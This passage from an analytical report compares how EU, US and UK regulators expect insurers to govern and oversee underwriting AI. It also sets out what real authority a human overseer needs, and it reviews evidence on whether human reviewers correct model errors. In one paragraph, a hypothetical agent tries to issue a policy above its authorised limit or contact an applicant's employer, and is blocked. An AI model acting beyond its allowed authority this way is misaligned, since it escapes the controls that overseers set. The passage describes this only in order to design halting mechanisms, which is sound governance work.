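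Under the bulletin, the department expects insurers to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI. Senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees are responsible for the programme. It should cover each AI system from design to retirement and include an inventory of predictive models, tests for errors and bias, checks for drift, and notice to consumers that the insurer uses AI. An insurer can build the programme into its existing risk management.

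GLMs get no special treatment. The Connecticut Insurance Department defines a predictive model as the mining of historic data with algorithms or machine learning to identify patterns and predict outcomes, which describes a GLM well. Its definition of an AI system is also wider than the EU's because it doesn't require the system to infer anything, so even a rules engine might fit.

As in the EIOPA Opinion, the insurer ranks its own systems. The bulletin gives it five factors for deciding how strict the controls should be:

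1. the nature of the decisions that the system makes or supports;
2. the type and degree of potential harm to consumers;
3. the extent to which humans take part in the final decision;
4. how transparent and explainable the outcome is to the consumer;
5. how much the insurer relies on data, models and systems from third parties.

The second factor is narrower than it sounds because the Connecticut Insurance Department measures harm by "adverse consumer outcome", which it defines as a decision that harms the consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. If a model misreads a laboratory result and leads the insurer to refuse a healthy woman cover, she is harmed, but the insurer could argue that an honest mistake broke no standard and so isn't an adverse consumer outcome. EIOPA's criteria aren't limited to harm that violates insurance standards.

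### When a reviewer lowers the ranking

The American approach differs most from the EU's high-risk rules on the third factor, human involvement. The bulletin doesn't specify how human involvement should affect the controls, but it is most naturally read as justifying lighter controls when humans are more involved. In the EU, adding a reviewer to a life underwriting model never takes it out of the high-risk class.

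Suppose Halden did business in Connecticut and its acceptance model recommended refusing 5,000 applicants a year. Halden could issue those refusals automatically or have an underwriter confirm or change each one. The AI Act requires the same conformity assessment and equally capable overseers in both cases. Under the bulletin, Halden could reasonably test the model less often if an underwriter read every refusal.

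That is sensible if the underwriter really reads them, because a company with a limited budget should spend more of it on decisions that nobody sees. But if she changes only 50 of the 5,000, the two versions produce the same answer for 4,950 applicants, and Halden has relaxed its checks on the model in exchange for very little. Those 4,950 refusals may all be right, but Halden has cut back the testing that would show whether they are.

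The bulletin can be read more strictly, because it refers to the "extent" of human involvement and not only to its presence. Before accepting lighter controls, a supervisor could ask how long reviewers spend on a file, whether they see the medical records, and what happened to the cases they changed. An insurer that wants its use of human reviewers to count in its favor should expect to supply this information.

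The EU also considers human involvement. A model's autonomy affects how much oversight Article 14 of the AI Act requires, and it is one of EIOPA's criteria for ranking a motor or home insurance model. But the Act always requires some oversight of a high-risk system, while an insurer that ranks its own models has no such minimum.

The bulletin is in some ways more specific about governance than the AI Act. The Connecticut Insurance Department expects an insurer's framework to address the scope of people's authority, chains of command, and the independence of decision-makers at successive stages of a system's life. It also expects insurers to address "constraints and controls on automation", which could include a limit on what a model may refuse without a referral.

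The bulletin also lists measuring a model's performance against expert review as one way to validate it. Halden could take 500 applications that the model has already decided, remove the scores, and have two experienced underwriters decide them afresh. Disagreements would show where the model or the underwriters need attention. The underwriters wouldn't be approving applications, so no applicant would have to wait for them.

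### From written programmes to examinations

Connecticut first checks written programmes through a certification, which insurers based in the state had to complete by 1 September 2024 and must complete every year after that. An insurer can certify that it complies with the law by means other than the programme in the bulletin, but it must describe those means to the Connecticut Insurance Department. The department can also ask for documents when it examines an insurer's conduct, whether as routine monitoring or in response to consumer complaints.

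The NAIC has been developing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool so that examiners in different states ask similar questions. The drafts of late 2025 covered, in order, how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what, how it governs them, and the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind them. Trade groups criticised the project heavily, but regulators were committed to a pilot in 2026 even though the tool still needed more drafts (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*).

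Mills's *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (2026) reports that the pilot started in 12 states in early 2026. By August, PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) described regulators as moving AI governance "from the policy manual into the examination file". In September the NAIC was widening the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Machine learning is the important category for life underwriting because it includes the ensembles that American insurers use to approve and deny applications automatically.

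The tool may or may not correct the main weakness of self-ranking, which is that an insurer can rank a model too low. If examiners look closely only at systems the insurer calls high-risk, they will miss such a model. A complete list of the insurer's systems helps, because an examiner can pick out an acceptance model with a low ranking and ask the insurer to explain it.

In *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, Levy (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them against it, while Congress stalled. In November, California's insurance department was asking insurers how they use AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

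### Colorado starts from the data

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. External data means information, such as credit scores, shopping habits or home ownership, that supplements or replaces traditional underwriting factors.

The state's insurance regulator implemented the law through Regulation 10-1-1, which first applied to life insurers. According to the NAIC, the regulation took effect in November 2023, and amendments extending it to private motor insurers and health benefit plans took effect on 15 October 2025. Unlike the NAIC's bulletin, the regulation is binding.

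An insurer that falls under it needs a documented governance framework. The board or a board committee oversees the framework, senior managers are accountable for it, and a committee drawn from several departments handles the work. The insurer must also keep an inventory of the external data and models it uses, have a method for assessing and prioritising their risks, and report to the state on its compliance. The insurer again does the ranking itself, but the law specifies which models it must rank.

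The choice of trigger has odd results. If Halden's mortality model used only the application form and the doctor's report, the Colorado regulation probably wouldn't cover it. If Halden added the applicant's credit history, the regulation would cover it, even if the model's decisions stayed the same. In the EU, the model would be high-risk in both cases. Colorado's approach makes sense if the concern is discrimination, because credit and shopping data can stand in for race in a way that a cholesterol reading mostly doesn't. It does much less for an applicant whose medical data the model misreads.

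Colorado also adopted a general AI law in 2024 covering consequential decisions in several fields, including insurance. The 2024 text would let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. It would treat insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's insurance-specific rules on external data, so it would change little for those that already follow Regulation 10-1-1. Legislators moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate a replacement, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to insurers' current duties.

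### New York starts from the outcome

New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which the state's financial regulator issued on 11 July 2024, covers the use of AI and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing across all lines of insurance. The letter sets out how the regulator interprets existing law, including the ban on unfair discrimination, but is not itself legislation. An insurer that ignores it takes the risk of relying on a different interpretation.

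The letter is more specific than the NAIC's bulletin about what an insurer should find out. The insurer first asks whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on people in a protected class. If it does, the insurer checks whether the effect has a legitimate, lawful and fair reason. Even if it has one, the insurer has to look for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet the same business need.

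One of the measures in the letter is the adverse impact ratio. Suppose an insurer offers standard rates to 90 per cent of applicants from one group and 72 per cent of those from another. The ratio is 72/90, or 0.8. A computer can calculate this, but people have to decide whether a difference in smoking rates fairly explains the gap, or whether a model without the credit score would predict almost as well. The first question is partly a legal judgement, while an actuary can answer the second by refitting the model.

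This is model oversight, and it doesn't require anyone to read an applicant's file. The letter is less useful for catching isolated errors, such as a diagnosis that belongs to another patient. Catching those depends mainly on the insurer telling the applicant the specific reasons for an adverse decision and where the information came from, which is also an expectation in the letter.

### Models from outside suppliers

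When an insurer buys a high-risk model, the AI Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer, while the supervisors' texts leave all of it with the insurer. EIOPA holds insurers responsible for the AI they use whether or not they built it, and expects them to get information from suppliers about the training data, capabilities and limitations. If a supplier refuses in order to protect its intellectual property, the insurer should make up for the missing information with contract clauses, external audits or its own tests.

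New York's expectations are similar. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*, an expert found the demands on third-party models and data the most striking part of the regulator's proposed letter. In Bloomberg Law's *New York Takes ‘Gingerly’ Approach Regulating Insurers’ AI Risks*, lawyers warned that a vendor's assurance that its data are unbiased won't be enough and advised insurers to run their own tests.

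This is a burden for a motor insurer that buys a risk score, because the insurer may not know which factors the score uses. The supplier has no duty to tell it under Article 13 of the AI Act, since motor scores aren't high-risk. The insurer can still run the score on old policies and compare the predictions with the claims, group by group. It can also refuse to buy a score that it can't test. Small insurers have less bargaining power, and they are also the most likely to buy scores.

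### Connecticut's proposal of December 2026

Connecticut has since proposed to go further. Insurers would have to test AI in underwriting and claims continually and have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions, according to Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (4 December 2026).

Requiring continual testing would be the smaller change, because the Connecticut Insurance Department, in its 2024 bulletin, already expects insurers to validate their systems and retest them "as necessary". That wording lets insurers decide when to retest, and the new duty would take away some of that discretion. Continual testing would also catch errors that appear after launch, such as those caused by a laboratory changing its units, if the tests compare current results with what the insurer would expect.

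Expecting insurers to be able to halt a system is a newer idea in American insurance supervision, and it brings Connecticut closer to the stop function in Article 14. The word "unauthorised" suggests a concern with AI agents. Suppose Halden lets an agent collect medical evidence and issue policies of up to €200,000. If the agent tries to issue one for €500,000 or write to an applicant's employer, software could block the action and alert a person. Halden would first have to write down what the agent may do.

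The same mechanism would not help against a model that refuses too many people with diabetes, because Halden authorised it to refuse applicants. Only the tests could reveal the excess refusals, and someone would then need the authority to act on the results. If Connecticut wants insurers to be able to stop a model that works as designed but makes bad decisions, it should say so in the final text.

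### The regimes compared

The table includes the AI Act for comparison. "Binding" refers to the text itself; the insurance laws behind the non-binding texts still apply.

| Regime | Lines covered | Who ranks the model | Oversight expected | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Life and health | Legislators, through the list | Capable overseers who can override and stop the system | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
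| EIOPA's Opinion | All, except high-risk systems | Insurer | Defined roles from the board down, more oversight if a system is hard to explain | No |
| IAIS application paper | All | Depends on national rules | Governance and accountability under existing principles | No |
| NAIC Model Bulletin | All | Insurer, partly by human involvement | Written programme under senior managers | No |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Life, private motor, health benefit plans | Insurer, for models with external data | Board oversight, inventory, reports to the state | Yes |
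| New York Circular Letter No. 7 | All | Insurer | Board oversight, tests for discriminatory effects | No |
| Connecticut's 2026 proposal | Underwriting and claims | Not yet settled | Ongoing tests, means to halt unauthorised actions | Not yet adopted |

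## What real authority over a model consists of

Supervisors in Europe and North America want insurers to make someone responsible for their models, but a person can have that responsibility without being able to change any decisions.

In the earlier case, a laboratory changes its units and Halden Life's acceptance model starts refusing healthy people. The chief underwriter is accountable for the refusals, but she gets her figures once a month. An analyst sees the refusal rate jump the next morning but can only send an email. A software engineer could block the laboratory's data in ten minutes, but she doesn't know that anything is wrong and isn't allowed to touch the model without a signed request. All three are doing their jobs properly, yet the model could go on refusing healthy people for weeks.

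The chief underwriter is answerable for the model, the analyst can see what it does, and the engineer can change it. People probably overlook these differences because they call all three "responsible". Being answerable for the model gives an overseer a reason to prevent harm, but she can do so only if she is able to see and change what the model does.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

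Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to work out when oversight is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
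- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues think that for a tool that recommends university applicants, it might be enough to be able to disregard the output and report problems to the provider, while a factory robot might need a stop button. A model that only advises underwriters resembles the admissions tool, but one that issues 75,000 decisions a year by itself, as Halden's does, seems closer to the robot.

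An overseer has no real authority over a model if she can only watch it, or if her only means of intervening are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to give her influence. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores her actions by default. An insurer can create a pseudo-option unintentionally. If Halden's overseer may request a change to the model, but the request waits six weeks in a software queue, she can only watch the model during that time.

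The overseer needs only enough knowledge to achieve her aims. Her self-control depends a good deal on the job, not only on her character. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Monitoring an underwriting model's refusal rate that doesn't change for months is probably similar.

The right intentions are the hardest of the four conditions for an insurer to ensure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper that builds on these conditions, offers interface designers no sure way to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though it suggests that more satisfying work might help.

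Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Being answerable is not a separate condition. On this account, an insurer that wants someone to be morally responsible for a model has to give her the means to control it, and putting her name on an organisation chart is not enough.

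### Five powers and who holds them

The third premise of the argument for oversight is that the reviewer has the power to change the outcome. Whether that is true depends on which power one means. Job titles and committees vary between insurers, but a common arrangement looks roughly like this:

| Power | Who usually holds it | What can block its use |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to deploy a model | Chief actuary or a model committee | Launch dates, money already spent, closed vendor models |
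| Change a threshold | Chief underwriter | Reinsurance terms, sales targets, too few underwriters |
| Send a group of cases to referral | Chief underwriter, through the team that maintains the rules engine | Software queues, too few underwriters |
| Override one case | Underwriter, up to a personal limit | Instant prices, filed rates, reinsurance terms, the need to treat like applicants alike |
| Stop the model | Chief executive or executive committee | Lost sales, lack of a fallback |

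In an insurer like this, the people who could stop the model rarely read the files. An underwriter who does read them, and notices that the score overstates the risk of thyroid disease, can correct only the case in front of her. Other applicants with the same condition get the wrong loading until she persuades the chief underwriter to act. Spreading oversight across several functions, as EIOPA suggests, makes it even more important to write down who may do what.

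Even a skilled reviewer can leave many errors uncorrected if she lacks the power to change decisions. The reviewer in the earlier example corrected 54 of 200 wrong refusals. If reinsurance terms ruled out half of those corrections, she would correct only 27, however carefully she read the files.

### Prices that arrive in seconds

When an adviser submits a form through a portal, the price can come back within seconds, too quickly for anyone to review it first. An overseer therefore has to act either before the price is calculated or after the customer has seen it.

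Halden's overseer could act beforehand by setting limits. She could have the software hold back any premium above three times the standard rate and refer the case to an underwriter. She could also refuse to release a tariff that raises any group's premium by more than 20 per cent until somebody explains the increase. These limits work however fast the software runs, but they catch only the kinds of error she anticipated.

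Intervening after a price has been quoted helps only some people. Halden can refund a customer it overcharged, but it may never hear from someone who saw an absurdly high price and went elsewhere. The premise that the overseer has power over the outcome therefore mostly fails for individual prices, but it can hold for the tariff if the overseer has a say before its release.

### Filed rates in the United States

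American law can remove all power to override a price. In most states, motor and home insurers must file their rates and rating rules with the state regulator and may charge only the prices those filings produce. Some states require approval before the insurer uses the rates, while others let the insurer use them as soon as it has filed them.

Suppose the filed model quotes a driver $740, and an experienced underwriter is convinced that $600 would be fair. She can't charge $600. If the model used another driver's accident, she can correct the record, rerun the model and charge the new price, because it still comes from the filing. If the data are right but the model is wrong, the insurer has to change the filing, and the new rate applies to every similar driver. Even returning to last year's rates can require another filing.

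A rule against departing from filed rates protects customers from underwriters who would charge whatever they think a person will pay. It also lets the regulator examine the model, which is itself a form of oversight. In some commercial lines, insurers leave room for judgement by filing a range within which the underwriter can add or deduct a percentage for features of the particular business.

The restriction matters less for life insurance because US states mostly don't approve life premiums in this way, though they forbid unfair discrimination between people of the same class and equal life expectancy. EU law generally stops member states from requiring advance approval of premiums, so a European insurer usually can't cite a filing as the reason it can't correct one customer's price.

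### Reinsurers that fix the rules

A life insurer often passes part of each policy to a reinsurer under a standing agreement. The reinsurer accepts its share automatically, as long as the insurer follows agreed underwriting rules. The insurer can submit an unusual case separately, and the reinsurer decides whether to take it.

If Halden's reinsurer takes 80 per cent of every policy, a death under a €200,000 policy costs Halden €40,000. The agreed rules call for refusal above a score of 4.0. Suppose an underwriter reads the file of an applicant who scored 4.3, decides that the score is wrong and accepts him. Unless the reinsurer consents, it may decline to pay its €160,000 if he dies, and Halden would bear the whole loss. The software lets the underwriter override the score, but her manager would probably disapprove.

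A reinsurer will seldom object if Halden refers more cases or refuses more people, but it has strong reason to object if Halden becomes more lenient. Reinsurance terms therefore most restrict the correction of wrong refusals, which is what the applicant most needs from a reviewer. An insurer can loosen this restriction by negotiating a margin for exceptions, or a promise that the reinsurer will answer individual requests within a day or two.

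### Vendor models closed to inspection

If Halden buys its model from a vendor, its overseer may control how the score is used but not the model itself. She can refer groups of cases, stop using the score and, if the vendor's instructions leave it open, choose the threshold. She can't correct the weight the model gives to thyroid tablets, and without access to the model's internals she may struggle to show that this weight is the problem.

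If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it could also install a new version that she didn't ask for. An applicant who scored 1.4 when she tested the model in spring might then score 1.6 in autumn. Her power to refuse deployment is worth very little in that case, because it covered only the first version. A contract can fix this by requiring notice, a trial period and continued access to the old version.

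Halden should ask for these terms before signing. Once it has connected the score to its rules engine and committed to paying for a minimum number of scores, a threat to leave isn't very convincing.

### Sales targets and the cost of stopping

Halden automatically accepts about 280 applications each working day. If each would bring in €300 a year and all those customers went elsewhere during a stoppage, five days without the model would cost €420,000 in annual premiums. Based on the earlier figures, the model would wrongly refuse four people in the same five days. Few overseers would stop it to prevent four wrongful refusals, and it isn't obvious that they should.

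Referring the 20 automatic refusals a day to underwriters would protect the same four people with far less disruption, because healthy applicants would not wait longer for an automatic acceptance. An overseer who can only let the model run or switch it off will tolerate many errors. If she can also change thresholds and referral rules, she can correct small problems without switching the model off.

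Targets interfere with those measures too. If the chief underwriter is paid a bonus based on the share of applications that go through automatically, lowering the acceptance threshold from 1.5 to 1.3 reduces her bonus. Evidence that the model is too lenient is rarely conclusive, so even if she acts in good faith, she has a reason to wait for another month of data. The insurer could remove the target or let someone without such a target set the threshold.

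### Exceptions and like treatment

Even when underwriters are free to override the model, their overrides can make prices depend on who complains. For example, the model might give two women with the same blood pressure, age and history a 40 per cent loading. If one woman's adviser complains, a sympathetic underwriter may give her the standard rate, while the other woman still pays the loaded price of €28 a month for the same cover.

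Whether the underwriter should override the model for one applicant depends on her reason for the exception. If a cardiologist's letter shows that a reading was taken during a panic attack, she has information about this applicant that the model lacked, and an individual override is right. If she thinks a 40 per cent loading is too high for a reading of 150, her objection applies to everyone with that reading. She should take it to whoever controls the loading, and Halden should then look for the customers who have already paid too much.

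This makes records of overrides valuable for more than audits. Ten overrides for the same reason are decent evidence that the rule is wrong.

### The UK's senior managers regime

The UK's senior managers regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, is probably the most developed attempt to assign duties to named people. It covers whatever the insurer does in a manager's area, including its use of models, but is not specific to AI.

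A summary by the vendor Curvestone divides the regime into four parts. The regulator approves named people for the most senior functions. Each person has a statement of the responsibilities they answer for. They must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their area, and conduct rules govern their own behaviour.

If the insurer breaks a rule, the manager is liable only if the regulator shows that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. If Halden were British and had unlawfully refused people because of a disability, an investigator would want to know which figures the manager received, what she asked about them and what she did when the refusals rose. The regulator could fine her or ban her from the industry.

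The regime has no set responsibility for AI, as Addleshaw Goddard point out, so firms decide for themselves who holds it. At Halden it could be the chief actuary, whose team builds models, the operations chief, who runs the software, or the chief underwriter, who relies on the results, and each could sincerely believe that one of the others is responsible.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the authorities weren't doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA replied by pointing to its existing framework and a review already under way (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes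 regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA's board and published in July, groups uses of AI into stages by the role left to the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. At the consultant stage, the AI recommends and the human decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors results while the AI acts within agreed limits.

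Mills finds that the senior managers regime works well for the first three roles, but he sees a possible gap for approvers and observers. Opaque models and drift could make it hard for the regulator to identify who was really responsible, and hard for that person to exercise "meaningful human control".

Most of Halden's business would fall into that gap. An underwriter who reads a referred file with the model's suggestion beside it is a consultant. If she only confirms refusals the model has drafted, she is an approver. For the 75,000 automatic decisions, Halden's people are observers at best.

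Firms told Mills they wanted to know what the existing accountability model requires, above all which steps count as reasonable, and none said it wanted a different model. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) summarises the review's pointers on human review, which are that reviewers need the right information and the ability to question the output, and that firms should decide where approval is necessary, what the reviewer sees and how to record the reviewer's challenges. Controls should be stricter where the stakes are high or the action is hard to reverse.

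The FCA's guidance *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and from firms' trials. Governance and accountability form one of its three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The lawyer Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

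The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* says that the government and the regulators want to halve the burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) while keeping individual accountability robust. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that in October the FCA proposed fewer approvals of senior managers and an end to the Certification Regime, under which firms themselves vouch each year for certain staff below the top level whose work could do significant harm. A model's day-to-day overseer may well work at that level, so the proposal could concentrate formal duties even more among executives who never review individual cases.

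### Blame without control

The main objection to the regime is that it can assign blame to someone who had no control. A senior manager signs for a model that a vendor built and may since have updated. She can't inspect it, and reinsurance terms limit what she can change. When the model goes wrong, the regulator and the public have someone to blame, but the causes of the error remain unaddressed. If Sterz and colleagues are right, a manager without power or knowledge isn't morally responsible for the outcome, whatever her statement of responsibilities contains.

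Defenders can answer that the law requires only reasonable steps. A manager has a good defence if they demanded a way to stop the model, were refused and took the matter to the board, but not if they never asked. The duty therefore covers trying to obtain control as well as using it.

They can also argue that a manager who is liable for a model, and may lose her career over it, has a strong reason to insist on a working stop function, access to the logs and proper terms with the vendor before she accepts the job. Mills argues that if firms race to adopt AI, they might treat fines as a cost of growth, and that personal accountability could restrain them because a fine on the company doesn't resolve the case against the individual.

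This is a plausible prediction about behaviour, but liability could also make people demand paperwork. A signed validation report and a quarterly attestation are cheaper than a fallback system, and they look good in a file. Whether a manager asks for the paperwork or the fallback system depends largely on what the regulator accepts as reasonable, so vague guidance can affect the oversight itself.

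The reply is also stronger for executives than for the people below them. A chief underwriter can negotiate with a reinsurer or find money for another analyst. An overseer two levels down may have neither option and can still be blamed informally, in her appraisal or after an incident. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. The experiment wasn't about insurance, but it gives some reason to doubt that naming a powerless overseer will make her feel responsible.

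The objection therefore holds against an insurer that only names someone to oversee the model, but it is much weaker if the executive who is liable gives that person enough authority.

### A mandate for Halden's overseer

Halden could give its overseer, a senior actuary, authority over the model through a written mandate approved by its board. The AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary authority but does not list what that authority includes, so the details below are one possible answer.

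1. The overseer controls the use of the life acceptance model, including its thresholds, the mortality score that Halden buys and the software that extracts medical readings. A named deputy has the same powers in her absence.
2. No model or new version goes live until she has released it in writing. Contracts with vendors must make this possible.
3. She may lower the threshold for automatic acceptance or send any group of cases to referral, as long as this adds no more than 40 files a day. The software team carries out her instruction within one working day. Raising the threshold also requires the consent of the chief underwriter and, where the treaty says so, the reinsurer.
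4. She may stop automatic refusals immediately and for as long as she considers necessary. Underwriters then decide those cases, which do not count towards the 40.
5. She may stop automatic acceptances by the model for up to five working days. The rules engine continues to accept applicants who disclose no illness, and underwriters decide the rest. Only the executive committee may end the stop early or extend it, and it gives the board's risk committee its reasons in writing.
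6. She may override any individual decision before or after Halden issues it, within the law and the customer's contract. If her reason applies to other applicants, she also changes the rule and has staff search the past year's decisions for similar cases.
7. She may accept applicants outside the reinsurer's rules, at Halden's own risk, up to a total of €2 million of cover a year.
8. She receives daily figures on refusals, referrals and overrides, and can open any file. She has an annual budget of €100,000 for outside tests and medical advice.
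9. At least three days of her week are reserved for this work. Her pay does not depend on sales or on the share of automatic decisions. She reports to the chief risk officer and may go directly to the chair of the risk committee.
10. She records every use of these powers. If anyone prevents her from using them, she records that person's name and reasons, and responsibility for the consequences passes to that person within Halden.

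The numbers are based on Halden's capacity. At the limits in the third and fourth clauses, its ten underwriters would share 160 files a day, with 28 minutes for each file instead of 45. That pace would be uncomfortable but possible for a few weeks. The €2 million would cover ten policies of €200,000, enough to correct some obviously wrong refusals without putting the company at risk.

The tenth clause covers who is to blame within the company. It makes an executive more hesitant to tell the overseer to leave the model alone until the end of the quarter, though it can't change anyone's duties to a regulator.

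If the laboratory changed its units, an overseer with this mandate would see refusals rise from 20 a day to perhaps 80, and could stop automatic refusals that morning. Underwriters would then have 180 files to review, which would leave 25 minutes for each, and they would soon notice a cholesterol reading of 193. The overseer could then refer only that laboratory's cases to them, restore automatic refusals for the rest, and have the previous day's decisions reversed.

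Halden's executives would probably resist the fifth clause most, because of the €420,000. That figure is too high, given the fallback. If the rules engine could safely accept half of all applicants, underwriters would have 200 files a day to review, with about 22 minutes for each. Halden could keep selling life insurance, though many customers would wait longer for an answer.

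## Whether human reviewers correct a model's mistakes

An overseer may be able to reverse any refusal, but this helps applicants only if she, or the underwriters who read the files, can recognise wrong decisions, are willing to change them, and don't also change too many correct ones.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether insurance underwriters correct a model's mistakes, by having them review its decisions on real applicants and then checking the results against later claims. The closest evidence comes from car loans, recruitment, bank lending and health claims, and some of it applies to life underwriting better than the rest.

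### How much underwriters disagree

A reviewer's judgement is only useful as a check if it is reasonably reliable. In 2015 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave 48 underwriters at a large insurance company the same cases to price, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*. Executives expected the prices to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent, so one underwriter might ask for $9,500 a year and another $16,700 for the same risk. The company's claims adjusters differed by 43 per cent on identical claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book that Kahneman later co-wrote.

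Kahneman called this unwanted variation "noise", and the test a noise audit. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) ran audits at two unnamed financial companies and described them in *Noise*, a Harvard Business Review article. Managers wrote several realistic case files, and each participating employee spent about half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four of them. Everyone worked on the same day so that nobody could leak the cases, and the employees didn't know that the test was about consistency. For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two amounts by their average, so assessments of $600 and $1,000 gave 50 per cent.

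The average was 48 per cent at the company with about 70 participants and 60 per cent at the one with about 50. Experience made almost no difference, as staff with at least five years in the job averaged 46 and 62 per cent.

These results probably overstate the disagreement among life underwriters. The insurer's cases concerned fraud cover for financial firms, as Kahneman explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Underwriters price such cover largely by judgement, whereas life underwriters work from manuals that suggest a loading for each condition. Even so, *Dating Death* (Xu, 2019) found that medical underwriters rarely agree on life expectancy in the American life settlements market, where investors buy existing life policies from the people they insure.

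### Why a biased formula can beat a fair-minded expert

A model gives the same answer every time it receives the same data, so it has no noise of this kind. It can still be biased, meaning wrong on average. Kahneman sets out how the two kinds of error add up in Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. If judgements follow a bell curve, two people picked at random differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, so a typical difference of 48 per cent implies a standard deviation of roughly 43 per cent. If the professionals at that company were right on average, their mean squared error would be 0.43², or about 0.18. A formula that set every amount 40 per cent too high would have a slightly lower mean squared error of 0.40², or 0.16.

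Once somebody finds that formula's error, they can easily correct it by dividing every amount by 1.4. Noise can't be corrected this way because it makes some amounts too high and others too low. As Kahneman points out to Nesterak, noise is also invisible in any single decision. An underwriter who asks for $16,700 has no reason to suspect that her colleague would have asked for $9,500.

The equation doesn't account for who bears the error. Noisy underwriters charge some people with diabetes too much and others too little, while a model biased against diabetes overcharges all of them, and they will get similar quotes from any other insurer that uses the same model. This is a reason for humans to oversee a consistent model even if its total error is smaller than the underwriters'. Their main task is to find the bias, and an underwriter who reprices each file by her own judgement mostly adds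 noise.

### Machines against underwriters in car lending

The best direct comparison of automated and human underwriting comes from American car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) studied 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to a machine or to human underwriters. The machine's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults.

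In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The humans did much worse on risky and complex ones, while the machine's performance stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider near underwriting thresholds where the underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. An insurer might see the same problem if an underwriter's bonus depended on sales.

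This is awkward for insurers, because they usually accept easy cases automatically and refer difficult ones to people. But Jansen and colleagues make clear that the experiment compared full automation with human underwriting, and nobody in it reviewed the machine's decisions. Car loans that go bad also do so within months or a few years, so a lender can train its model on plenty of recent outcomes. A life insurer has to wait much longer for deaths, so its model may be less accurate. Profit is also a poor measure of whether applicants were treated fairly, especially since the machine charged higher interest rates.

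### What people do with a model's advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to produce gains where the humans were already better than the AI. If that holds in insurance, an underwriter who reviews a model's decision should improve it when she is better than the model at that case and make it worse when the model is better.

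One reason for the losses is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The same reviewer can have both tendencies.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest recent experiment on whether oversight by professionals prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic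 and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third got grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

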